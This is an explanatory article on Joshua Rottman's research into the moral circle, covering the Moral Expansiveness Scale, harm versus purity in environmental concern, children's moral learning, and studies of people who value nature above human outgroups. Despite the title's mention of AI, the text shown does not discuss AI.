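# Joshua Rottman's research on the moral circle and what it implies for moral concern about AI

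## Who is Joshua Rottman, and how do psychologists measure moral concern?

Joshua Rottman is a psychologist at Franklin and Marshall College in Pennsylvania who studies how children and adults come to treat some beings and things as morally important but not others. Almost everyone agrees that a child's pain matters, but people disagree much more about whether a chicken, a redwood or a convicted murderer matters. To explain these differences, Rottman studies what children learn from the adults around them, how disgust contributes, and how people rank the natural world against other human beings.

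Rottman studied cognitive science at Vassar College and earned a doctorate in psychology at Boston University. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's profile *Assoc. Prof. Joshua Rottman*, Deborah Kelemen supervised the doctorate and Liane Young of Boston College co-supervised it. Kelemen studies how children explain the natural world, and Young studies moral judgement. Both later became Rottman's co-authors. He finished in 2015 and has worked at Franklin and Marshall since, apart from a sabbatical at the Oxford centre, a university institute for practical ethics.

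Rottman runs the Developing Moral Values Lab at Franklin and Marshall, a small group of mostly undergraduates that studies adults and children between 5 and 10. The lab studies why people differ over which entities deserve moral consideration, and why some care deeply about the planet while others think humans may exploit it. It also studies what it takes to count as a good person, how people decide whom to trust for information, and whether they admire someone who changes their mind when the evidence goes against their own group. *Children and adults think truth-seeking should prevail over partisanship* (Rottman, Favilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that American adults and children aged 6 to 9 praised people who followed the evidence rather than their group's belief, though less strongly when the participants' own political side was at stake.

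### The moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings and things that a person thinks deserve moral consideration, meaning that their interests or existence matter for their own sake. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the idea in his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. Graham, Waytz, Young and colleagues (2017) describe the usual picture as a series of rings around the self, with more distant targets of concern farther out.

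Singer's title reflects a historical claim that the moral circle has grown. In their review of the field, *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) see little doubt that it has. They cite the rights movements of the twentieth century, campaigns for basic rights for chimpanzees, and New Zealand's Whanganui River, which now has the legal status of a person.

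The trend conceals a lot of variation, even within one person over a short time. Early researchers gave people a list of entities and had them mark which were in their moral circle and which were out. In 2009 the psychologist Simon Laham showed that people who crossed out the entities they wished to exclude ended up with larger circles than people who picked the ones to include. Laham later found that people who had to name three members of their circle reported larger circles than people who had to name fifteen, presumably because naming fifteen was harder and the effort made the circle feel small. So the size a study reports for a person's moral circle depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

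These studies don't establish who ought to be in the moral circle. Even if nine in ten people put chickens outside it, chickens may still belong inside. This is easy to overlook because participants make moral judgements about what entities *deserve*, but a tally of their answers only describes what they think. Marshall and Wilks (2025), who study children's moral circles, say explicitly that they make no claims about how wide those circles should be.

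People's actions can also differ from the moral views they profess. The philosopher John Danaher interviewed Rottman in November 2021 for episode 95 of the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions, "The Psychology of the Moral Circle". In the introduction, Danaher recalls being raised to believe that everyone has equal moral worth and admits that his daily conduct does not fit that belief. Most of the studies below measure what people profess.

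### Feeling and choosing

Much of the psychological work suggests that whether people include an entity in their moral circle depends on mind attribution, the judgement that it can think, choose or feel. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds along two separate dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity for hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Agency includes self-control, judgement, memory, communication and thought. The more experience people saw in an entity, the more they thought it had moral rights, whereas perceived agency was linked to responsibility.

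The pairing makes sense because a person can wrong something for its own sake only if they can make things go worse for it, and pain and fear are the plainest ways for things to go worse. But the ability to plan and choose makes an entity answerable for what it does. A newborn can suffer, yet nobody blames it for anything. Hardly anyone wonders whether a corporation feels pain, even though it plans, signs contracts and pays fines.

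People can attribute too much mind to something or too little. Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like mental capacities to something that is not human, and it tends to increase moral concern for things like pets or forests. Dehumanization means attributing reduced mental capacities or humanity to other people, and it tends to make people less willing to defend them. People may make either mistake because it suits them. In one experiment that Crimston and colleagues review, meat-eaters became less willing to grant animals moral standing when they were about to eat meat. This suggests that the link between mind and concern probably runs both ways. People care about what seems to feel, and they may also see less feeling in what they would rather not care about.

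### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a questionnaire that measures how much moral consideration a person gives in total. This total, which the paper calls moral expansiveness, depends on both how many kinds of entity receive any consideration and how much each one receives. An in-or-out list does not record how much, so it cannot distinguish someone who would give up a kidney for a stranger from someone who merely thinks strangers shouldn't be tortured.

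Participants first read a short explanation of moral circles. They then place each of 30 entities in one of four zones:

- **Inner circle (3 points).** The entity deserves the highest concern. The participant has an obligation to ensure its welfare and feels personally responsible for how others treat it.
- **Outer circle (2 points).** The entity deserves moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
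- **Fringes of moral concern (1 point).** The entity deserves minimal concern, and the participant owes it nothing personally.
- **Outside the moral boundary (0 points).** Concern for the entity would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The score is the sum, ranging from 0 for someone who cares about nothing on the list to 90 for someone who puts all 30 entities, including terrorists and rose bushes, in the inner circle. The entities come in ten groups of three, so each group can add at most 9 points. The averages below are from the first study, for which the team recruited 117 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

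| Group | Entities in the American version | Average (0–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered people | US president, US soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | gay person, person with an intellectual disability, refugee | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | foreigner, supporter of the opposing party, person of another religion | 4.52 |
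| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon National Park | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

The average total was 44, about half the maximum. Participants agreed closely about family and friends but much less about the environment. The standard deviations, which measure how far answers spread around the average, were 0.40 and 2.39 respectively. Totals did not differ detectably by age, gender, religiosity or political conservatism, although economic conservatives tended to score slightly lower.

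Two rows fit badly with the idea that concern follows the capacity to feel. The environment group ranks above chickens, fish and bees, yet few people think that the Grand Canyon can feel fear. Murderers come last, although presumably nobody doubts that they feel pain. Crimston and colleagues leave it open whether people deny villains' feelings or think that villains have forfeited concern by what they chose to do. If the second explanation is right, agency would matter to moral standing after all, because people could lose standing through their choices. The team also had 91 people rate every entity on the list for its capacity to feel fear and pain. Those who saw more feeling across the list tended to have higher totals for moral concern. The correlation was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so most of the variation in totals is left unexplained.

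These scores have some limitations. The researchers excluded anyone who ranked villains above family or ingroup, reasoning that they weren't taking the task seriously. This rule is sensible, but it would also exclude anyone who sincerely held that view. Averages also varied between samples. A second American sample from the same marketplace averaged 54, ten points above the first, so no single group's average should carry much weight.

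The scale originally included a category of objects, such as rocks. Most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of objects, and their answers were not very consistent with one another. The researchers therefore dropped the category, and the finished scale contains no artefacts or machines.

### What the scores predict

Giving a high score requires no sacrifice, so the scores may measure how generous people like to appear. Crimston and colleagues spent most of their six studies testing this possibility. In the second, 119 people weighed distant causes against national ones (protecting old-growth forests or preventing another US recession, for instance), said how likely they were to donate a kidney to people ranging from a charity worker to a convicted murderer, and imagined giving part of an inheritance to animal and environmental charities. Higher scorers favoured the distant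 causes and were more willing to give. After the team accounted for age, gender, religiosity, general moral values and how central being moral was to a person's self-image, the scores explained a further 8% of the variation in the policy choices and 3 to 4% in the donations.

In the third study, participants imagined that a dictator was about to wipe out a group, and said how many of its members would have to be at risk before they would die in its place. The groups included people from their home town, prisoners, chimpanzees, ants and coral reefs. Participants who scored higher on the scale were somewhat more willing to die for these groups, even after accounting for seventeen other predictors, including empathy. The scale explained only about 2% of the variation beyond those predictors. The instructions in these early studies also mentioned sacrifice, which could have nudged people towards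 consistent answers later on. The researchers removed the word from the fourth study onwards, and still found the relation.

Only the last study measured behaviour. Eighty-nine Australian psychology students could write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee in the United States. They got no extra course credit for writing and were warned that the campaign might disrupt farming. Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of writing by about 6%. These increases accumulate over a 90-point range, but the effect could plausibly have been close to zero, and writing a few lines about a chimpanzee is a modest sacrifice. The scale seems to measure more than what people say, but the evidence about behaviour seems thin.

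In the second and third studies, people who valued equality and the protection of nature scored high, as did people who felt connected to the natural world or identified with all humanity. People who gave weight to purity, judging acts wrong because they defile or contaminate whether or not anyone gets hurt, tended to score lower.

### Is there a budget of concern?

Two people can get the same total score while caring about different entities. Suppose their answers differ on only twelve entities. The first person puts the six outgroup and stigmatized people in the outer circle and leaves the six plants and low-sentience animals outside the boundary. The second does the reverse, and so has no concern for refugees. Each gets 12 points from those twelve entities, so their totals are the same.

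In an Oxford talk summarized in St Cross College's *Dimensions of valuation* (2022), Rottman said that two people may be equally expansive and still differ greatly in how much they value strangers over animals. He contrasted moral expansiveness with what he called moral capacity. He suggested that people may treat moral concern as "a finite, zero-sum resource", so that extending it to new entities dilutes it elsewhere. Someone can behave as though caring about whales left less care for refugees, even if nothing in human psychology requires that tradeoff.

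The same question came up in the Philosophical Disquisitions interview a year earlier. Danaher and Rottman discussed whether the circle can expand indefinitely, whether people have a limited budget of moral concern, and whether most people underuse the budget they have. The last possibility matters because if people normally stay well below their limit, the circle could widen for a long time without taking concern away from anyone.

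As a first check, the 2016 data don't look much like a fixed budget of moral concern. Totals in the first study differed by as much as 67 points between people, so if people have budgets, the budgets vary widely in size or in how much of them people use. People who cared more about nature also didn't care less about outsiders. Concern for outgroups correlated positively with concern for high-sentience animals (0.36) and for plants (0.21), and had close to no correlation with concern for the environment (0.15). Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, reports on a study of political differences with a similar result. American-style "liberals", people on the political left, extended concern further outward than others did but still put those closest to them first.

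These comparisons between people cannot rule out a limited budget of moral concern. Some participants may rate everything high, which would produce positive correlations even if each of them cared less about foreigners because they cared more about forests. A better test compares how the same person rates different groups, as Rottman did in a 2021 study of people who value nature above human outgroups and people who do the reverse.

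## How do people come to see nature, and new kinds of acts, as moral matters?

Many reasons for protecting a forest are about human needs, such as clean water and a tolerable climate. Psychologists call these reasons anthropocentric, and they call concern for the natural world itself biocentric. Rottman (2014) argued in *Breaking down biocentrism* that biocentric concern has at least two sources, which work quite differently, though one person can have both.

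One reason people see nature as a moral matter is concern about harm. People don't want to hurt beings that can suffer, and some people see such beings in nature. The same psychology makes them care about other humans, but here it applies to a wider moral circle. This concern depends on attributing minds to nature, and Rottman cites several experiments in which anthropomorphism strengthened it.

The other source is concern about purity, which doesn't require seeing nature as having a mind. Someone may regard nature as God's creation and feel a sacred duty to preserve it. Rottman expects secular people to have a version of this too, because they also treat some things as sacred and refuse to trade them for anything.

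Suppose a company cuts down an old forest. A person concerned about harm looks for the victims, such as the owls that lose their nests. If the company moved every animal somewhere just as good, this person would have much less to object to, unless they also saw minds in the trees. Children often do, and when they explain why trees deserve protection, they frequently mention how trees suffer when someone chops them down. A person concerned about purity objects that the company has defiled a forest that had stood untouched for centuries. Moving the owls wouldn't resolve that objection, and even a single logging road might defile the forest.

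Concerns about purity may explain why Americans ranked old-growth forests and the Grand Canyon above chickens on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. But Rottman's article is a short theoretical argument with no new data, and the scale doesn't measure people's reasons for their answers.

### Advice for conservation campaigns

In *Hindering Harm and Preserving Purity*, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2015) used this distinction to recommend arguing from harm when a campaign can point to distinct victims. Polar bear cubs make good examples, probably because cuteness makes an animal seem more human. For a damaged ecosystem with no identifiable victim, they think appeals to purity will often work better. They also recommend these appeals for political conservatives and for people who aren't inclined to anthropomorphize. Purity also suits a problem like climate change, which hardly anyone sets out to cause,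 because people condemn impure acts fairly harshly even when they are unintentional.

The advice about conservatives rested on one 2013 study by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then the only published direct comparison of the two kinds of message. A text about purifying a contaminated environment made conservatives' general attitudes toward the environment more favourable, but not liberals'. A similar text about harm changed neither group's attitudes.

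Both kinds of argument can backfire. In one experiment, people who had watched chimpanzees dressed up as entertainers gave less to wildlife charities than people who had watched a conservation video about wild chimpanzees. Arguments about harm to humans can distract people from the environment. People who care about nature only for human benefit also tend to do less to conserve it.

People who care a lot about purity in general tend to oppose measures against climate change, so Rottman and colleagues don't suggest making people care more about purity. A campaign has to present damage to nature as a defilement in itself. Even then, religious audiences may disagree about what purity requires. Some Christians want to keep the earth as God made it, while others believe that God gave it to humans to exploit.

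### Does the amount matter?

If purity is a separate kind of concern, people should reason about it differently than about harm. In *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, Rottman and Young (2019) tested whether one difference is how much quantity matters. Contamination often seems all-or-nothing. People dislike the idea of wearing a sweater that belonged to someone unsavoury, even after a thorough wash. Rottman and Young proposed that moral judgements of impurity work the same way, so that a trace seems nearly as bad as a large amount.

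An alternative theory predicted the opposite. Earlier studies had found that people pay less attention to intentions when they judge impure acts than when they judge harmful ones. If people trade intentions off against outcomes, they should give outcomes more weight when they judge impure acts.

The researchers wrote pairs of harmful and impure acts and used the same words to vary the amount in both. In one pair, someone kills two or 50 deer, and someone draws graffiti on two or 50 churches. In another, someone gives another person a tiny or huge bruise, and someone builds a tiny or huge house on sacred ground. Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100. The third study used much smaller amounts, such as a drop or a teaspoon.

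In *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, Adetula, Forscher and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania, with lightly adapted versions of the acts. The table shows how many points worse participants judged the larger amount to be.

| Study | Participants | Harmful acts | Impure acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottman and Young, study 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
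| Rottman and Young, study 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| Rottman and Young, study 3 (small amounts) | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Adetula and colleagues | 783 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

Amount mattered more for harm than for impurity in every study. It still mattered a little for impurity in the American studies, and Rottman and Young accept that the difference may be one of degree. They had matched the two sets of acts for overall wrongness, so the impure acts weren't worse overall. In a pilot study, they found no sign that the impure acts provoked stronger emotions.

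The evidence has some weak points. In study 2, the more impure people thought an act was, the less its amount affected their judgement (a correlation of −0.69 across 16 acts). In study 3 this correlation was only −0.12, which weakens the case that impurity itself makes people ignore quantity. Adetula and colleagues also objected that the original statistics didn't allow the effect of amount to vary between people and between acts. When they corrected this, the result of study 3 was no longer statistically significant, although the three studies together still supported the claim.

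The African result has its own difficulty, because participants rated even the smaller impure acts at about 87 out of 100, which left little room to rate the larger ones higher. This is less of a worry for the American ratings, which averaged around 68. The African team also excluded over a third of the remaining participants for failing attention checks, but got consistent results with them included.

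### Is impurity just another kind of harm?

Kurt Gray, one of the psychologists who separated experience from agency in the 2007 study of minds, doubts that purity is a separate kind of moral concern. In *The theory of dyadic morality*, Gray's group argue that acts seem wrong when people perceive harm in them, and that acts people already think immoral come to seem harmful. On this view, somebody who condemns graffiti on a church has a victim in mind, perhaps the congregation.

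Disgust alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people condemn an act. *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link*, another paper from the group, points out that sex within marriage involves bodily fluids, yet few people call it immoral. It suggests that people judge disgusting acts to be wrong when they also perceive them as harmful.

The dosage studies count against the simplest version of this theory. If people condemned graffiti on churches according to how much harm it did, they should judge graffiti on fifty churches much worse than on two, just as they judge fifty dead deer much worse than two. Gray could reply that the harm people perceive in impure acts doesn't grow much with the amount. They might think, for example, that defacing one church insults God as much as defacing fifty.

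Participants also rated how harmful the acts were, which allows a partial check of whether perceived harm explains their judgements of wrongness. In Rottman and Young's second study, Americans rated the impure acts as clearly less harmful than the harmful ones (55 against 68) but about equally wrong, so something other than perceived harm seems to have contributed to their judgements. The African participants, however, saw nearly as much harm in the impure acts (79 against 80). As the amount increased, their harm ratings also rose by about 7 points for harmful acts and by less than 2 for impure ones. Their judgements of wrongness could therefore have followed perceived harm, as Gray would expect.

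The studies are good evidence that people are less sensitive to quantity when they judge impure acts, but they don't establish that people condemn these acts without thinking of a victim. A better test would use acts that people consider equally harmful at every dose and that differ only in how impure they seem.

None of the acts involved cutting down a forest, but Rottman and Young mention one consequence for conservation. If people think the first trace of pollution accounts for most of the wrong, they may feel free to pollute an ecosystem that is already slightly degraded. Someone motivated by purity might fight hard to protect an untouched forest but care little about a partly logged one nearby, even if more animals live in the logged one.

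### Does nature have a purpose?

A person who thinks someone has defiled nature must have some idea of how nature ought to be. Rottman's 2014 article mentions in passing one possibility, that people may object to violating the "telos" of natural kinds, the purpose each kind supposedly has. By then, Rottman had worked with Deborah Kelemen on teleological thinking, the habit of explaining things by a purpose they supposedly serve.

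In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested this habit on physical scientists, who should be least prone to it. Physical scientists reject purpose-based explanations of natural phenomena when they have time to think, and the researchers wanted to know whether they would still do so in a hurry. Participants judged explanations true or false, some at speed and others with no time limit. The false explanations gave natural things a purpose, as in the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Undergraduates did the same task, as did other adults of similar age to the scientists.

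All three groups accepted more of the false purposes when rushed. The scientists remained accurate on control statements, so rushing hadn't simply made them careless. They accepted fewer false purposes overall than the other groups, but their scientific training may not be the reason. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a follow-up in which humanities academics were no more prone to the error than the physical scientists. Long education of any kind seems to help people suppress the habit without getting rid of it.

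People who see nature as a kind of agent are more prone to this habit. Patheos' *Under pressure, even scientists say things exist for a purpose* (2012), a blog post about the study, reports that in every group, participants who believed strongly in God or believed that nature is powerful accepted more false purposes. Religion can't be the whole explanation, though. Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015) showed pictures of natural phenomena to non-religious adults in the United States and Finland. The participants more often judged that some being had made these things on purpose when they had to answer quickly.

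These experiments measured what people think is true about nature. They didn't test whether teleological thinking makes anyone care about it morally, so the link to purity remains a proposal. Such thinking could increase or reduce moral concern. A person who thinks a forest has its own proper end may see logging as a violation of that end, while someone who thinks trees exist to give humans timber has a reason to cut them down.

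### Learning from aliens

Wherever concern about purity comes from, children have to learn which acts count as impure. In a chapter of *The Moral Brain*, Rottman and Young explain that children can learn about harm by seeing that a victim is in pain, feeling some of that pain themselves, and noticing adults scold the culprit. Even preschoolers can use someone's tears to judge whether an unfamiliar act is wrong. But children can't learn this way that a food is taboo, because nobody cries when someone eats it.

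Rottman and Kelemen (2012), in *Aliens behaving badly*, studied this kind of learning by inventing acts that no child could already have an opinion about. They introduced seven-year-olds to aliens doing odd things on another planet, such as filling a forest with cotton balls. To separate the effects of feelings and norms, they induced disgust in some children, told some that the behaviour was unnatural, and did both with others.

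The children quickly came to see the acts as wrong. In the 2015 article, Rottman and colleagues took this as evidence that talk of disgust and unnaturalness can be enough to produce moral views about the environment, with no appeal to harm. The Psychologist reported that the children also condemned the aliens' acts toward the environment more often than their acts toward themselves. This could be because children think nature needs protecting. But children may also suspect that cotton balls are bad for trees, in which case Gray could explain the result by perceived harm.

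A follow-up by Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, suggested a weaker role for disgust. Seven-year-olds more often judged strange, apparently harmless acts to be wrong after adults told them about disgust or anger, but not after merely being made to feel disgusted. Psychologists already disagreed about whether disgust can turn a neutral act into a moral matter, and some earlier experiments had failed to find this effect. The evidence for the influence of what adults say seems stronger.

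Adults teach children about fairness in similar ways. *The moral, or the story?* (Rottman, Zizik and colleagues, 2020) examines storybooks and direct testimony as ways of changing children's views on whether rewards should be shared equally or according to merit.

But a child who learns a new rule hasn't necessarily widened their moral circle. The seven-year-olds learned that filling an alien forest with cotton balls is wrong, but they may not have thought the forest mattered for its own sake. Some purity rules narrow the circle by excluding people. Rottman and Young compare the idea that a mere trace can contaminate to the "one-drop rule" of the American South, under which one distant African ancestor was enough to destroy a person's supposed racial purity.

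### When the circle shrinks

*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that in several domains people's moral concern narrows as they grow up, rather than expanding from their families to everyone else. The paper defines moral concern as a sense of obligation to help or protect others, and mostly compares children of about 5 to 7 with children of 8 to 10 and with adults.

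Animals are the clearest case. When asked whom they would save, American children aged 5 to 9 tended to choose two dogs over one person, while adults chose one person over even 100 dogs. The children valued pigs a little less than dogs, but still usually chose ten pigs over one person. Later studies found similar results in Poland and Spain. On an adapted version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, four-year-olds put more animals at the centre of their moral circles than ten-year-olds did, while the ten-year-olds put more people there.

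Younger children also give less weight to relationships and distance when judging whether someone has to help. In one study, children aged 5 to 10 heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and said whether a parent, a friend or a stranger had to help. The youngest children thought all three did. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only parents did. In a separate American study, younger children were more likely than older children and adults to say that a bystander had to help someone in need, whether that person was near or far away.

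When children have to pick between dogs and a person, they choose the dogs. A tendency among five-year-olds to just say yes to questions about helping can't explain that choice, though it could explain some of the results about bystanders.

Some of the narrowing probably comes from learning what other people in the culture believe. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought that friends and strangers must help. In Uganda, older children were even more likely to think so than younger ones, so the circle doesn't have to shrink with age. American children's explanations also fit this account. Younger ones talked about how sad or badly hurt the person was, while older ones tended to say that people get to choose what they do, which sounds like individualism picked up from adults.

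Children may learn to exclude animals in the same way. Eating pork regularly, for example, could teach a child that pigs don't matter without anyone saying so. Children are less likely than adults to categorize farmed animals as food, and more likely to consider an animal's intelligence even when adults would eat it.

Marshall and colleagues also suggest that young children may not realize that helping means giving something up, or that helping one person can mean not helping another. If so, an older child who says that a stranger needn't help may care just as much about the victim as a younger child does, but better understand what the stranger would have to give up.

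The review offers these explanations as possibilities. Most of the studies were done in Western countries, and all of the central ones concern what children *say* people should do. On some measures of behaviour, children become more generous with age, for instance by giving more stickers to strangers. In some studies, they also become more willing to share fairly with outgroups. A ten-year-old may therefore give more to a stranger than a five-year-old would, but be less convinced that people have to give.

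## Does caring about nature mean caring less about people?

Most adults wouldn't save two dogs instead of one person, but many rate nature as deserving more moral concern than people outside their own groups. *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021) reports three studies with 985 participants in total, over a third of whom valued nature more than human outgroups.

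Rottman and colleagues use "tree-huggers" for people who attribute greater moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to people from marginalized or stigmatized groups, and "human-lovers" for those who do the reverse. The labels reflect only this comparison, not how someone feels about humanity as a whole. A tree-hugger may value family and friends far above any forest, and a human-lover may still care a good deal about forests. This helps explain how over a third of participants could be tree-huggers when most adults would save one person over 100 dogs. That dilemma was about whose life to save, and it didn't describe the person as belonging to a stigmatized group.

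The researchers had also predicted that the two types would give the same total moral concern, because people often treat concern as zero-sum. They were right. The tree-huggers' totals were no higher than the human-lovers', even though someone who extends moral concern to redwoods might seem to have a wider moral circle than someone who stops at foreigners.

The result fits badly with the model of the moral circle as a series of rings, in which people extend concern to nature only after extending it to every group of humans. Drosinou, Palomäki and colleagues (2025), in *HEXACO personality dimensions as predictors of environmental attitudes*, summarize the 2021 study as showing that people typically extend concern to outgroups first and nature second, while some put nature first. So the rings may describe the usual order, though a large minority of people don't follow it.

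### Why a total hides the ranking

Suppose three people fill in the Moral Expansiveness Scale, scoring each of 30 entities from 0 to 3. Twelve are animals, plants or natural places, and six are outgroup or stigmatized people. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Maya | Tom | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the 12 natural entities | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average for the 6 outgroup and stigmatized people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
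| Points from the other 12 entities | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 68 |
| Nature average minus outgroup average | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Maya and Tom have the same total, but subtracting one average from the other reveals that Maya is a tree-hugger and Tom a human-lover.

But the difference score doesn't show how much someone cares about people. Priya has the same score as Maya, so she is just as much a tree-hugger, yet she gives outgroups as much concern as Tom does. A tree-hugger doesn't necessarily care little about people, and may just care even more about nature.

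The share of tree-huggers in a sample also depends on how much higher someone must score for nature than for outgroups to count as one. Someone who averages 1.6 for nature and 1.5 for outgroups might well score higher for outgroups a week later. "Over a third" is good evidence that tree-huggers are common, but another reasonable sorting rule could give a noticeably different share.

### Do equal totals mean a fixed budget?

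If everyone had the same fixed amount of concern, tree-huggers and human-lovers would have equal totals, as they did in the 2021 study. But their totals can also be equal when nobody's concern is limited in this way. Imagine two towns, each with four residents who rate their concern for nature and for outgroups from 0 to 3.

| | Town A: nature / outgroups | Town B: nature / outgroups |
|---|---|---|
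| First tree-hugger | 3 / 0 | 3 / 2 |
| Second tree-hugger | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| First human-lover | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Second human-lover | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 |

In both towns, the two ratings add up to 3 on average for tree-huggers and for human-lovers. In Town A, every resident's ratings add up to exactly 3, so each extra point for nature means one fewer for outgroups, and the correlation between the two ratings is −1. In Town B, the correlation is +0.6, so residents who care more about nature tend to care more about outgroups too.

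The averages match in both towns because ratings of nature vary as much as ratings of outgroups. The covariance between the difference of any two ratings and their sum equals the variance of the first rating minus the variance of the second, so it does not depend on the correlation between the ratings. Equal totals are therefore weak evidence for a fixed budget, even though a fixed budget would predict them.

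The correlation is more informative, and the available data look more like Town B. In the first study, correlations with the Moral Expansiveness Scale were mostly positive, and Drosinou and colleagues say the 2021 study also found a positive relation.

### Seeing minds in animals and missing them in people

The third prediction in the 2021 study was about mind attribution. Compared with human-lovers, tree-huggers tended to attribute more mental capacity to animals and less to members of outgroups. Rottman and colleagues conclude that tree-huggers both anthropomorphize and dehumanize more. One might have expected people who readily see minds in animals to readily see them in strangers too.

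Both terms are comparative here. Someone who sees more fear in a dolphin than other people do isn't necessarily wrong. A tree-hugger may attribute less thought or feeling to refugees than a human-lover does and still believe that refugees have far richer minds than dolphins.

The study also can't establish that mind attribution causes the ranking. People may instead see less mind in those they already don't care about, or a third factor could produce both. For example, someone who has often been let down by other people and gets on better with a dog might come to think more highly of animals' minds and less highly of strangers' minds, and also to care more about animals and less about strangers.

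Experiments can separate these possibilities better than surveys, because the researcher decides what participants learn about the animal. *Humans First* reports six studies with 2,217 participants, in which most people gave humans priority even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. Believing that an animal has a rich mind could still matter for tree-huggers, who are a minority and whose ranking of animals and humans also depends on how they see outgroups.

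Mind attribution is also unlikely to be the whole explanation for valuing ecosystems, since concern about purity doesn't depend on it.

### Outside the United States

The early evidence about tree-huggers came from limited American samples. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in other researchers' surveys from around the world. One part of the data covered 7,443 students in 42 samples, and the other covered 640,178 people in 86 nationally representative samples from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, long-running surveys of public attitudes. All three researchers behind the 2021 study took part.

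In every dataset, at least 25% of participants were "tree-huggers", who valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature, leaving at most about 40% who did neither. Tree-huggers are clearly not unique to the United States, although they seem to be the less common of the two types in these data.

The percentages are hard to compare with those from 2021. Rottman and colleagues set out to measure how much moral worth people attribute to particular kinds of entity, whereas the big social surveys cover topics from religion to trust in parliament and were not designed to measure moral circles. Respondents to the European Social Survey, for example, read about a person who "strongly believes that people should care for nature" and say how much they resemble that person. Someone who wants clean rivers for their grandchildren could report a strong resemblance without thinking that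 a river matters for its own sake.

Comparing answers to separate survey questions creates another problem. If the question about nature is easier to agree with than the one about people, more respondents will look like tree-huggers. The large sample doesn't fix this, because every respondent gets the same wording. The cross-national study confirms that both types are common in many countries, but it is less reliable on exactly how common they are.

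National characteristics explained only 5 to 7% of the variation in how much moral worth people attributed. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for total concern in *Moral expansiveness around the world*. They gave the Moral Expansiveness Scale to 6,665 students in 41 samples, and country accounted for about 4% of the variation in total scores. So two people from the same country can easily differ more than the averages of two countries do.

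Prioritizing nature was more common in countries with better environmental performance and higher human development (usually measured by life expectancy, schooling and income). Perhaps people worry more about forests once their own lives are secure. But voters who prioritize nature may also push their governments to protect it, which would improve the country's environmental performance. A comparison between countries also doesn't show that richer people within a country are more likely to prioritize nature.

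### Ranking nature first and caring less about people

In their cross-national study, Law and colleagues found that people who valued nature over humans showed more outgroup bias, though this link was weaker than the one with pro-environmental attitudes. They also found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans, which seems to conflict with the first finding.

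Town B shows how both can be true. Its tree-huggers give outgroups 1 point on average, while its human-lovers give 2. But across the whole town, people who care more about nature also tend to care more about outgroups. A person can count as a tree-hugger by rating nature high or by rating outgroups low, so any group of tree-huggers will tend to include some people who care little about outgroups, even if caring about nature never makes anyone care less about people.

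Caring about nature doesn't seem to reduce people's concern for others, and the two often go together. In *Social mindfulness predicts concern for nature and immigrants across 36 nations*, Kirkland, Van Lange and colleagues (2022) report that social mindfulness predicts both. Social mindfulness is roughly the habit of leaving other people a choice, for instance by not taking the only blue pen when there are several black ones. Ranking nature *above* outgroups, however, is associated with somewhat more bias against them.

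In 2021 the researchers took equal totals as evidence that people treat concern as zero-sum, but the much larger dataset gives that idea little support. Total concern also seems to vary with how people see their society. In the study of 41 student samples, Kirkland and colleagues found smaller moral circles among people who trusted others less, who thought the social fabric was breaking down, or who perceived more economic inequality. They found no detectable link with actual income inequality. The study was correlational, so distrust may not be the cause of the smaller circles.

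### When people have to choose

People can give everyone a high score on a rating scale, so ratings can't show what people do when there isn't enough for everyone. *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), by Law, Bae, Young and Syropoulos, compared ratings made without a limit to the way people divided a fixed budget. The study addressed a popular claim in American politics that people on the left care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

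In a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, people who rated outgroups higher also tended to rate their relatives higher. Another 899 adults then completed two tasks. First they freely rated close others, outgroups, animals, plants, future generations and several other categories. Then they divided 100 points of moral concern among the categories.

When participants could rate each entity freely, caring more about distant entities again didn't mean caring less about close ones. When they had 100 points to divide, it did, but this was unavoidable because points given to plants couldn't go to anyone else. Dolan reports that liberals gave more points than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly fewer to family and friends. Even so, both groups gave the most to those closest to them.

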